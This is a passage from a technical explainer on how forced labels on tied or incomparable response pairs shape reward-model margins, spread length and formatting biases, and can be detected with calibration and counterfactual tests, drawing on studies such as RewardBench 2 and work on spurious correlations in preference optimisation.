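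Guo and colleagues also counted ties in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses, and found identical scores in 17.0% of pairs. In a popular version reduced to chosen and rejected responses, 12.1% of pairs are still ties. In one of them, both responses correctly state that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and both scored 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred. The tie disappeared when someone converted scores into winners, so no annotator was forced to choose. The owner of such a dataset can count these labels if the original scores are still available.

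| Dataset | Judge | Ties | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with and without personal memories | The users themselves | 18.0% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023–24 | Public | 18.7%, plus 17.0% "both are bad" | Chen and colleagues |
| Three Arena datasets | Public | 30–40% | Tang and colleagues |
| Earlier Arena conversations | Public | 29.4% | Guo and colleagues |
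| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 17.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, chosen/rejected version | GPT-4 | 12.1% | Guo and colleagues |

Some ties are between equally good responses that are easy to compare, so the tie rate doesn't measure how often responses are incomparable. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models gave correct, equally good answers.

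Studies disagree about how much the tie rate depends on how evenly matched the models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across all pairs of Arena models with enough votes, about twice that for closely matched pairs, and a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the winning model's lead. Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship, but they measured how evenly matched the models were by the gap between their overall ratings, which may be a poor guide to how close two particular models are in direct comparisons.

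A fifth seems a reasonable first guess at the share of labels that don't reflect a preference when people judge ordinary chat responses. The share could well be higher in reward-model training data, where both responses often come from the same model and so may differ less. It could be quite different for specialised tasks. A tie rate taken from other data also doesn't show whether undecided annotators chose at random or used the same tie-breaker.

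## What forced labels do to gradients and reward margins

A coin-flip label changes a reward model's scores just as much as a label from an annotator with a firm preference. But over many labels, coin flips cancel out and pull margins towards zero, so on average they make a reward model less confident. Overconfident margins mostly have other causes, such as collecting a single label per pair or recording a majority vote as unanimous.

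### The push from one label

The reward margin for a pair of responses A and B is m = r_A − r_B. If the label favours A, the loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers the loss, so it pushes the margin up with strength 1 − σ(m). A label for B pushes the margin down with strength σ(m). In both cases, the strength equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite label, so the labels it had rated least likely move the scores most.

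| Margin in A's favour | Push up from a label for A | Push down from a label for B | Average push from a coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.48 |

One label for A and one for B cancel exactly at a margin of 0, but at a margin of 2 in favor of A, balancing one label for B takes more than seven for A. Labels chosen by coin flip therefore have no average effect at a margin of 0 and pull any other margin back towards 0.

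If a share p of the labels favours A, the average push is:

p(1 − σ(m)) − (1 − p)σ(m) = p − σ(m)

The margin m stops changing when σ(m) equals p, at m = log(p/(1 − p)). Seven votes in ten give a margin of 0.85, nine in ten give 2.20, and an even split gives 0. The margin depends only on the share of votes, so a vote decided by a coin flip counts as much as one that reflects a real preference.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores can match every vote share, training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the vote shares and the model's predictions. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Pairs that appear more often count for more in the average, so they have more influence on the final scores.

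Labels on similar pairs can take the place of many labels on one pair, because the optimiser can change a margin only by changing the network's weights. A change that raises the score of summary B also tends to raise the scores of similar summaries. If annotators chose the more complete summary in 700 of 1,000 similar pairs, the network can learn a margin of about 0.85 in favour of completeness, even though each pair has only one label.

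This averaging also determines how much coin-flip labels distort the margin. If the network treats 1,000 coin-flip pairs alike, the fitted margin will typically differ from zero by about 0.06. With only ten such pairs, it will typically differ by about 0.6, which implies a 65% chance that one response is preferred even though annotators had no preference.

### Why coin flips shrink margins

A common worry is that forced choices cause overconfidence, because the dataset records a clear win where the annotator saw none. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that with fair coin flips and enough labels, the opposite happens. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which allows for ties:

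P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θe^(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

θ is at least 1 and controls how readily annotators declare ties. The first formula equals σ(m − log θ), so A has to lead by log θ before an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring it. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses with equal scores, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

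Liu and colleagues then assume that annotators who would have declared a tie choose at random when they have to pick a winner. A's share of the forced labels is its share of real preferences plus half of the ties. Training an ordinary reward model on those labels gives this margin:

learned margin = m + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−m)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−m))]

The logarithm has the opposite sign to m, so it pulls the learned margin towards zero. The shortfall never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), however large the true margin is.

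Suppose θ is 3 and the true margin is 1. About 47.5% of annotators prefer A, 10.9% prefer B, and 41.5% have no preference. If the undecided annotators flip a coin, A gets 68.3% of the forced labels and the learned margin is log(0.683/0.317), or 0.77. Among annotators with a preference, 81% chose A, so the forced labels understate their agreement.

A θ of 3 means that annotators call half of all evenly matched pairs ties, which is high. If equally good responses tied as often as closely matched models on Chatbot Arena (21.1%), θ would be about 1.5 and the shrinkage would be slight:

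| True margin | Learned margin, 21% ties between equals | Learned margin, 50% ties between equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 3.51 |

These figures depend on the Rao-Kupper model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe an alternative by Davidson, in which annotators who have a preference follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Under Davidson's model, coin flips would shrink a true margin of 1 to 0.79 if the tie rate t between equally good responses is 21%, and to 0.50 if it is 50%. Small margins are multiplied by 1 − t² under Rao-Kupper and by 1 − t under Davidson. Both models predict shrinkage, but by different amounts, and forced labels cannot be used to tell which is right because they contain no ties.

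Liu and colleagues cite, as evidence that people often have no clear preference, an analysis in which other researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. The average margin was close to zero for many pairs. In one pair, with an average margin of 0.0027, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses just ask what kind of running or program the user wants. But a margin near zero doesn't show that annotators were undecided, because annotators with strong preferences would also produce one if they split evenly. Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled data with ties and ran their own experiments on labels from language models.

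Smaller reward margins need not do much harm. If every margin shrank by half, a developer could halve the drift penalty β, and the ideal assistant would stay the same. In practice, margins shrink more where more annotators are undecided, and no single value of β can correct for that. Arguably, this uneven shrinkage needs no correction, because a developer may want a weaker push where few people care which response they get.

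### How one label becomes a large margin

The theorem assumes each pair has enough labels for coin-flip labels to cancel out. If a pair has only one label, and it favors A, gradient descent always increases the margin m, because 1 − σ(m) is always positive. A larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimizes it.

The push weakens quickly as the margin grows. If each pass through the data moved the margin by exactly the size of the push, the margin would reach 2 after about 8 passes, 4 after roughly 55 and 6 after about 400. A model's confidence in a memorised label therefore depends partly on how long and how aggressively the developer trains the model.

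Butler and Whelan give the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. The best-fitting scores are finite only if the competitors cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison against the other. Two responses compared only with each other, and only once, fail this condition because the winner forms one group and the loser the other. The fitted chance that the winner is preferred is then 100%. Asking one labeller to rank several responses, as Ouyang and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because the top-ranked response beats all the rest.

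That result applies to a model that can give each response any score. A reward model computes its scores from text, so if it represents two pairs similarly but they have opposite labels, it can't fit both labels well. A sufficiently flexible network can fit both by memorising the labels, which means learning incidental details that distinguish the two pairs. If a label was chosen at random, memorising it gives the model a large margin in an arbitrary direction.

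*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how much damage one label can do. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, while options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting scores put it infinitely far above option 1, and a system that maximises the learned reward will always choose it. If two options of equal worth are compared only once, the label is a coin flip, but the fitted margin is still infinite in favour of whichever option wins.

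Zhu and colleagues present this as an explanation for an observation by Ouyang and colleagues, who found that a reward model's loss on new data can rise after the first pass through the training set. Many developers therefore stop after one pass. (Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the recorded labels with soft labels from the model itself.)

Recording only the majority vote causes the same problem when a pair has several labels. Suppose ten annotators judge the two tenancy summaries and seven pick B. If the developer trains on all ten labels, the margin settles at 0.85 in B's favour. If the dataset contains only the majority verdict, the record is identical to one from a 10–0 vote, and the margin again has no finite optimum. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training sets a target probability of 100% for every chosen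 response, which only an infinite margin can reach. For a response that people only slightly prefer, the right target is well below 100%.

The argument also applies to DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, summarises an analysis by Azar and colleagues. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred. Raising the chance of preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, so DPO gives a large reward for small gains near certainty. If the recorded preference is 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite β can keep the ideal assistant close to its starting behaviour. DPO also overfitted in a small synthetic experiment that Azar and colleagues ran.

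When a separate reward model learns a huge margin on a training pair, the weight changes that produce the margin do harm because they also alter the scores of new responses in erratic ways. The margin itself is harmless, since the assistant will be writing new responses. DPO trains the assistant directly, so the assistant memorises the label.

A tie-breaker that many annotators share can also inflate margins, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

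### What margins look like in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller margins to pairs that annotators found close or disagreed about. They trained separate models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some models learned from the majority verdict on each pair, and others from every annotator's label as a separate example. The researchers then scored 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

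They counted a pair as an agreed preference if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and as an agreed tie if most annotators called it a tie. For each pair, they recorded the model's predicted chance that people would prefer the response it scored higher. The table gives the averages, along with those for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a larger public reward model.

| Model and test data | Training labels | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
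| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, MultiPref | Majority | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley-Terry, MultiPref | All | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer2 | All | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork, MultiPref | Its own training data | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Ideally, the figure for agreed ties would be 0.50. It can't be lower, because the researchers always measured from the side of the response the model favoured, so any random error raises the average. Margins scattered evenly around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.9 would be enough to produce the 0.66. The table therefore shows that models typically favour one of two tied responses by a noticeable amount, but not that they lean in any particular direction.

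The models predicted agreed preferences, where no annotator backed the other response, with only moderate confidence. Some uncertainty is appropriate, because a few annotators can all agree by chance even when the true probability that an annotator prefers that response is only 80%.

Training on all labels brought the predictions for ties closer to 0.50, but it also reduced confidence about agreed preferences. The gap between ties and agreed preferences narrowed from 0.13 to 0.09 on MultiPref and hardly changed on HelpSteer2 (0.08 and 0.09). The extra labels seem to have made the models less confident overall without making them much better at recognising ties.

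Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models score the two responses in a diverging pair about as far apart as those in an agreed preference, even after training on all labels. They also trained models to predict each response's score on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scale instead of learning from wins and losses. When these models learned from aggregated scores, the average gap between two responses was 1.57 for agreed preferences, 0.86 for agreed ties, 1.22 for diverging pairs, and 1.34 for pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Diverging pairs fall about halfway between ties and agreed preferences, so the conclusion looks slightly too strong for this type of model. Still, the most divisive pairs got larger gaps than diverging pairs overall, when a good model would give them smaller ones.

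Margins weren't always near zero where annotators split evenly, even though vote shares alone would lead us to expect them to be. One reason is that majority labels hide the split. Another is that the researchers used held-out pairs, so even a model trained on every label had to predict disagreement from the text alone.

### Checking a trained model

A developer can test for overconfident margins on pairs that the model did not see in training. The developer groups the pairs by the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, then counts how often the labels agree. In a well-calibrated model, the predictions match the rates of agreement. If the model predicts 88% for a group (a margin of about 2) but the labels agree only 70% of the time, the margins in that group should be about 0.85.

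One label per pair is enough for this test, as long as each group is large. With 400 pairs, the agreement rate is accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points. But a group's average can hide differences between its pairs. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs in a group and evenly split on the other half. Labels will agree with the better response 75% of the time, and a model that predicts 75% for every pair will look perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish the unanimous pairs from the evenly split ones.

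To detect this, the developer needs several labels per pair, preferably from annotators who could declare a tie. The most useful pairs are those that most annotators called ties, because the spread of margins around zero on those pairs measures how arbitrarily the model chooses between equals. These pairs are hard to identify from only a few forced labels each, since four annotators choosing at random will all agree one time in eight.

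Calibration is also measured against the labels, even when they are biased. A reward model that has learned a tie-breaker the annotators share will predict their forced choices accurately and so pass the test.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, offer a ready-made test of ties. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six categories, and 102 of the prompts belong to a category called Ties, in which several answers are equally correct. One of them is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score for the category is a weighted combination of two tests:

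- Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
- The margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a reward model scores "red" 4, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5. It passes the first test because both correct answers score higher than the wrong one. It fails the second because the 1-point gap between red and green is larger than the half-point gap between green and brown.

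The paper's top models, all from 2025 or earlier, have Ties scores from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. Some are general language models acting as judges, not reward models with a single learned score.

| Model | Type | Average over all six categories | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Language-model judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
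| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language-model judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

A high average is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles ties. The Ties category has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points may be noise. Published averages are also not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omits the Ties category because it does not fit the study's evaluation method. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that surface patterns in the benchmark correlate with its labels, so overall scores may partly reflect those patterns.

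The Ties score depends heavily on the starting model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined preference data from several starting points and report the best result for each. The score was 54.1 starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, 76.4 from its instruction-tuned version, and 87.6 from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. A low score could therefore come from the starting model rather than from forced labels.

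Malik and colleagues also varied the number of passes through the data, which is relevant to the concern that models memorise labels. At the highest learning rate, meaning the largest weight changes per step, the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass to 35.8 after two and 31.1 after three. At the lowest rate, on the same data, it rose from 45.5 to 50.2, so repeated passes are evidently not harmful in themselves. Memorisation could explain the decline at the highest rate, but the average over all categories also fell, from 55.6 to 49.8, so the model may have got worse in general.

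The Ties category is a limited test of forced labels. Its answers are equally correct, so a model could score well and still give arbitrary margins to incomparable pairs such as the two tenancy summaries. The category also can't detect overconfidence, because both tests compare margins with each other. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make its predictions far too confident but leave its Ties score unchanged. A developer therefore needs the calibration test as well.

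### What an arbitrary margin does to the assistant

Suppose an assistant names each colour of the rainbow equally often, and the reward model scores "red" half a point above the other six for no good reason. With β at 0.1, the extra half point multiplies the ideal assistant's odds of "red" over each other colour by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so it answers "red" 96% of the time. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main experiments, it almost never says anything else. Its answers are still correct, but they lose nearly all their variety.

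The consequences are more serious for the tenancy summaries. If the assistant starts out equally likely to write either one, a half-point margin in B's favour will make it write B more than 99% of the time with β at 0.1. Users will then get a complete summary with a wrong deposit instead of an accurate one without the notice period, although annotators had no view on which was better. If the arbitrary margins favour completeness on some contracts and accuracy on others, the assistant will show no overall bias, but it will still write the same kind of summary almost every time for any given contract.

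Arbitrary margins also make optimisation look more successful than it is. Suppose a developer generates 16 equally good responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the margins between them have a standard deviation of 0.9, as in the calculation for Zhang and colleagues' ties, the chosen response will score about 1.1 points above average by chance, so the measured reward rises without any improvement in quality.

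Malik and colleagues' experiments suggest that this does little harm on tasks with right answers. They used reinforcement learning to train assistants against 17 reward models, then tested the assistants on nine tasks. Training against the reward model that scored only 31.1 on Ties raised the assistant's average from 54.1 to 60.2. Eight other reward models that matched the assistant's starting model and training prompts, some with much higher Ties scores, produced averages between 59.5 and 60.7. When the researchers instead used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the low-scoring model did worst of these nine reward models, with 48.0 against 51.2 to 53.8 for the others.

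Those results don't measure variety or how an assistant trades one quality against another, and arbitrary margins should matter most there. Consistently wrong labels did much more damage. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three reward models on flipped preferences, and the worst lowered the assistant's average to 38.0.

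## How length and formatting become tie-breakers

Random labels cancel out over enough pairs, but a tie-breaker that annotators share does not, and it also affects pairs on which nobody used it. An annotator sees both responses and can use length only when they are otherwise equally good. A reward model scores each response without access to the other, so it cannot limit the preference for length to ties. The closest it can come is to raise the score of every long response, including those that will later be compared with shorter and clearly better ones.

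### From a habit to a weight

Take a set of incomparable pairs in which one response is always one unit longer than the other (a unit might be 50 words), and suppose annotators pick the longer one 80% of the time. If the reward model adds a fixed amount w for each unit of length, training on these pairs alone settles where σ(w) is 0.8, which makes w equal to log 4, or 1.39. The pairs differ by only one unit, but the model applies the weight to any difference:

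| Extra length | Margin from length alone | Predicted chance that the longer response wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 units | 2.77 | 94% |
| 3 units | 4.16 | 98% |

Nothing in the labels supports the 98% figure. A neural network could learn that the effect of length levels off, but only if the training data includes larger differences in length.

Real datasets mix such pairs with others that have a clear winner. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out when a spurious feature gains weight in mixed data. They analyse DPO, but for the simple models they study, its loss is a logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected responses, so the result also covers a reward model of the same form. They assume that:

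- The score is a weighted sum of features, and each feature is either causal (it makes a response better) or spurious.
- Changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed does not change what people prefer.
- Margins are well below 1, so a straight line can stand in for the logistic curve.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others.

The second assumption is harder to defend when annotators share a tie-breaker, because padding a response changes the forced label without changing anyone's preference. The formula still applies because it depends only on averages of the feature differences, not on how annotators chose.

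With one causal feature (quality) and one spurious feature (length), both scaled so that the average squared difference is 1, the formula reduces to:

weight on length = 2(L − ρQ) / (1 − ρ²)

On average, the chosen response is longer by L and better by Q. ρ is the average product of the differences in length and quality, which is positive if better responses tend to be longer.

Moya and colleagues call the effect of L "mean bias." Suppose the incomparable pairs from the example make up 30% of the data, length is neutral in the other 70%, and the two responses in every pair differ in length by one unit. Then L is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.18, and ρ is zero, so the weight is 0.36. A response three units longer gets a margin of 1.08 from length alone, which gives it a 75% predicted chance of winning.

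The true weight could be much higher, because the straight-line approximation breaks down once the model is confident about the clear pairs. For example, if annotators pick the better response in 95% of the clear pairs, regardless of length, and the better response always leads by one unit of quality, minimising the exact loss gives a weight of 0.93 for length and 3.30 for quality. The clear pairs do little to hold the length weight down, because the model already predicts most of their labels and a well-predicted label contributes almost no gradient. A response that is one unit worse but four units longer therefore outscores the better one (3.72 against 3.30), although no annotator let length override quality.

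### Leakage from real quality

Length can also gain weight in the formula through ρ, the correlation between length and real quality, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. By their theorem, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero if either L or ρ is nonzero. The qualifier is needed because the formula subtracts ρQ from L, so the two effects can cancel.

They cancel when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge quality alone. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and winners lead by 0.3 on quality. Winners will then also lead by 0.15 on length, because better responses tend to be longer, and the formula gives length a weight of zero. So a correlation between length and quality is harmless as long as annotators ignore length and the model can measure the quality they are judging.

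A shared tie-breaker upsets this balance. If it raises the winners' average lead in length from 0.15 to 0.25, length gets a weight of 0.27, and the weight on quality falls from 0.60 to 0.47. The balance also fails if the model cannot detect quality. A reward model that can't check a deposit against a tenancy agreement may use length as a stand-in for care. If it could not detect quality at all, length would get a weight of 0.30 in this example, even if the annotators never considered length.

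### Why more data does not help

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The other comes from the weight on spurious features and would remain even with unlimited data from the same source. Collecting more labels therefore reduces the error from memorising annotators' random choices, but not the error from a tie-breaking habit they share, such as picking the longer response.

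The second part does harm only if the relationship between the spurious feature and quality changes after training. In one experiment, the researchers used DPO to train a language model on synthetic hotel comparisons. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and number of employees merely went along with quality. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant features no longer tracked quality, and 64% when they pointed the wrong way. In a smaller neural network, accuracy in the reversed case stayed near 25% however much data it had. (Their remedy is to add tied pairs to the training data.)

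This kind of change is hard to avoid in RLHF. Once an assistant learns that longer responses score higher, it writes longer ones, and the extra length soon stops indicating extra content.

The researchers tied the spurious features to quality throughout the data, so they did not test the case where annotators use such features only to choose between responses they cannot otherwise rank.

### An exchange rate nobody chose

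Each response in an incomparable pair is better than the other in some way, though the examples so far have treated the two as equal in quality. A forced label therefore also affects how the model weighs one real quality against another.

Suppose many pairs resemble the tenancy summaries, where one summary has an error, the other has an omission, and annotators who can't rank them pick the more complete one 80% of the time. To fit these labels, the reward model must penalise an omission by 1.39 more than an error. If 90% of annotators prefer the more accurate summary in other pairs that differ only by one error, the penalty is 2.20 for an error and therefore 3.58 for an omission. A summary with three more errors and two fewer omissions than another will then score higher, because it gains 7.17 points for completeness and loses only 6.59 for accuracy. No annotator was asked to compare summaries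 that differed in this way, and the annotators whose labels set the gap between the penalties couldn't rank even one error against one omission.

Labels chosen by coin flip also teach the model how to weigh omissions against errors. If the labels split evenly, the model learns that one omission lowers a summary's score exactly as much as one error. It will then predict that a summary with one error beats a summary with two omissions 90% of the time. But annotators who could not rank the original pair may be unable to rank this one either, since a small change often does not settle a choice between incomparable options. In a true tie, where the two responses are equally good, a margin of zero is correct and has no such side effect.

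The same labels can also train the reward model to score longer responses higher. A complete summary is usually longer than one with an omission, so these pairs don't show whether annotators preferred it for the clause the other omits or for the extra words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many comparisons there are, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one. Separating length from completeness requires pairs in which only one of them varies, such as a padded summary against a concise one with the same clauses.

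### What happens when labels are swapped

Wu tested how reward models respond to bad labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two types of model on the altered data: DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters and five training runs per condition, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters and three runs. Wu tested all of them on the same 8,552 unswapped pairs.

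Swapping a random 10% of labels has the same average effect as replacing 20% of them with coin flips, which gives the second column of the table. The last column shows the correlation between a response's length in characters and its score.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of coin flips | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Length–score correlation (Pearson) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.16 |
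| 10% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the chosen response higher, barely moved until most of the signal had gone. The average margin fell steadily, halving when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Random swaps that affect fewer than half the labels don't change which response the majority prefers, so the order of the scores should stay the same. The margins still shrink, and in theory a small one halves when a quarter of the labels are swapped and a large one halves sooner. A developer who monitors only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

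Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to swap based on the pairs' margins. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both types of model. DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of the clean model on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps, compared with 23% after the large-margin swaps. Wu concludes that bad labels do the most damage on ambiguous pairs, where people's choices are least stable.

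That conclusion doesn't apply to pairs that annotators can't decide between and label at random. If the low-margin pairs had been labelled that way, swapping their labels would have left them random and changed nothing on average. The damage implies that the original labels contained real information, which the swap reversed. In practice, the swap more closely resembles annotators sharing a tie-breaker that overrides a weak preference.

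For the same reason, the random swaps are harsher than real forced choices. Wu corrupted clear preferences as well as weak ones, whereas annotators flip coins only when they have no preference.

To test how the swaps would affect an assistant, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best of up to 64. The clean reward model then scored the selected responses. Selecting with a clean model raised the average score by 0.335, but selecting with a model trained on 50% swapped labels didn't raise it at all. Every model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress in each case. The scoring model was also trained on HH-RLHF, so this test can't detect any bias toward length that it shared with the models doing the selecting.

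Reliance on length seemed to grow as the labels got worse. Wu's main text reports a rise from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, but these figures can't be compared directly. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. The Pearson correlation rises to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped, which is evidence of growing reliance on length up to that point, but it then drops back to 0.15.

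It is also unclear whether the 0.39 would keep its sign if Wu repeated the training, because Wu gives one correlation per swap rate rather than one per training run. With half the labels swapped at random, longer responses are as likely to come out slightly behind as slightly ahead, so one run might rank long responses first and another might rank them last. Even a tiny weight on length could determine the order when every other weight is near zero. The result therefore suggests that a reward model can easily come to rely on length, but it does not show that random labels reliably produce a preference for long responses.

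### Measurements of length and formatting bias

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an analysis by Singhal and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that annotators chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across public preference datasets. In reward models trained on that data, this mild imbalance became a strong correlation between length and score.

An imbalance of that size doesn't show that annotators use length as a tie-breaker, because other explanations fit it equally well. In the earlier example, where 30% of pairs are undecidable and annotators choose the longer response in 80% of those, the longer response wins 59% of all pairs. It would also win 59% if every pair had a clear winner and the longer response was better that often.

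More recent work measures the bias in trained reward models. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. It pairs right and wrong answers in every combination of styles. *Patterning in Practice* reports results for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five training runs. The model picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, which is worse than guessing, when the wrong answer had the richer style.

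*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) estimates a weight like the w in the worked example. On pairs of short moral scenarios, each extra token (a word or part of a word) raised the log-odds that a reward model would prefer the longer one by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the model. Ten extra tokens would therefore raise an even chance of being preferred to 67–80%. The two sides of the pairs had almost the same average length, so the bias hardly affected accuracy. The bias would matter far more for an assistant that can choose how long its responses are.

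Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems. It paired a wrong answer first with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the same correct answer. An older DeBERTa model did no better than chance in the first pairing but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordier, so it was apparently rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer models penalised wordiness and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

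These studies measure which responses a reward model scores higher, but none of them traces the bias to undecidable pairs. The bias could come from forced labels, from annotators who actually prefer detail, from AI judges, or from how a developer filtered the data.

The closest evidence concerns language models acting as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with a tie option, and compared them with verdicts from twelve AI judges. When the human reported a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, with a range from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn the judges' shared tendency to break ties by length.

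Consulting several judges might not expose the problem. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the human, and in 57% of those cases the human had reported a tie. However, some of these apparent ties may have had a real winner, because only one person labelled each pair and the longer responses also differed in content.

A developer could test whether a length bias comes from undecidable pairs by extending the two-group comparison, in which only one group of annotators may abstain. The developer would train one reward model on each group's labels, using the same number of labels for both and leaving out abstentions, then compare how much each model rewards length. If the forced-choice model rewards length more, that would be good evidence that the bias came from undecided annotators.

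### Testing a reward model by changing one feature

A correlation between length and score is poor evidence that a reward model is biased toward length, because longer responses often contain more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges graded answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two groups of answer sheets had almost identical average scores (0.868 and 0.875), even though answers in the first group were 2.3 times as long. The judges were rewarding answers that met more of the criteria, and within a question those answers tended to be longer.

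A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing only the feature in question and measuring how the score changes. Ravuru and Srivastava developed a version for text classifiers. A language model edits the text to remove a surface pattern, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. The test then compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels in the training data, one classifier relied on nine and another on six, so a pattern's correlation with the labels does not prove that a model relies on it.

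For a reward model, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred responses to prompts like those the assistant will receive.
2. Make a second version of each response that differs only in length or only in layout. A program can strip out headings, bullets and bold type without changing a word. Changing length requires a rewrite, so someone must check that the new version adds and drops no facts.
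3. Score both versions with the same prompt and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, 400 responses will give the average to within about 0.1.
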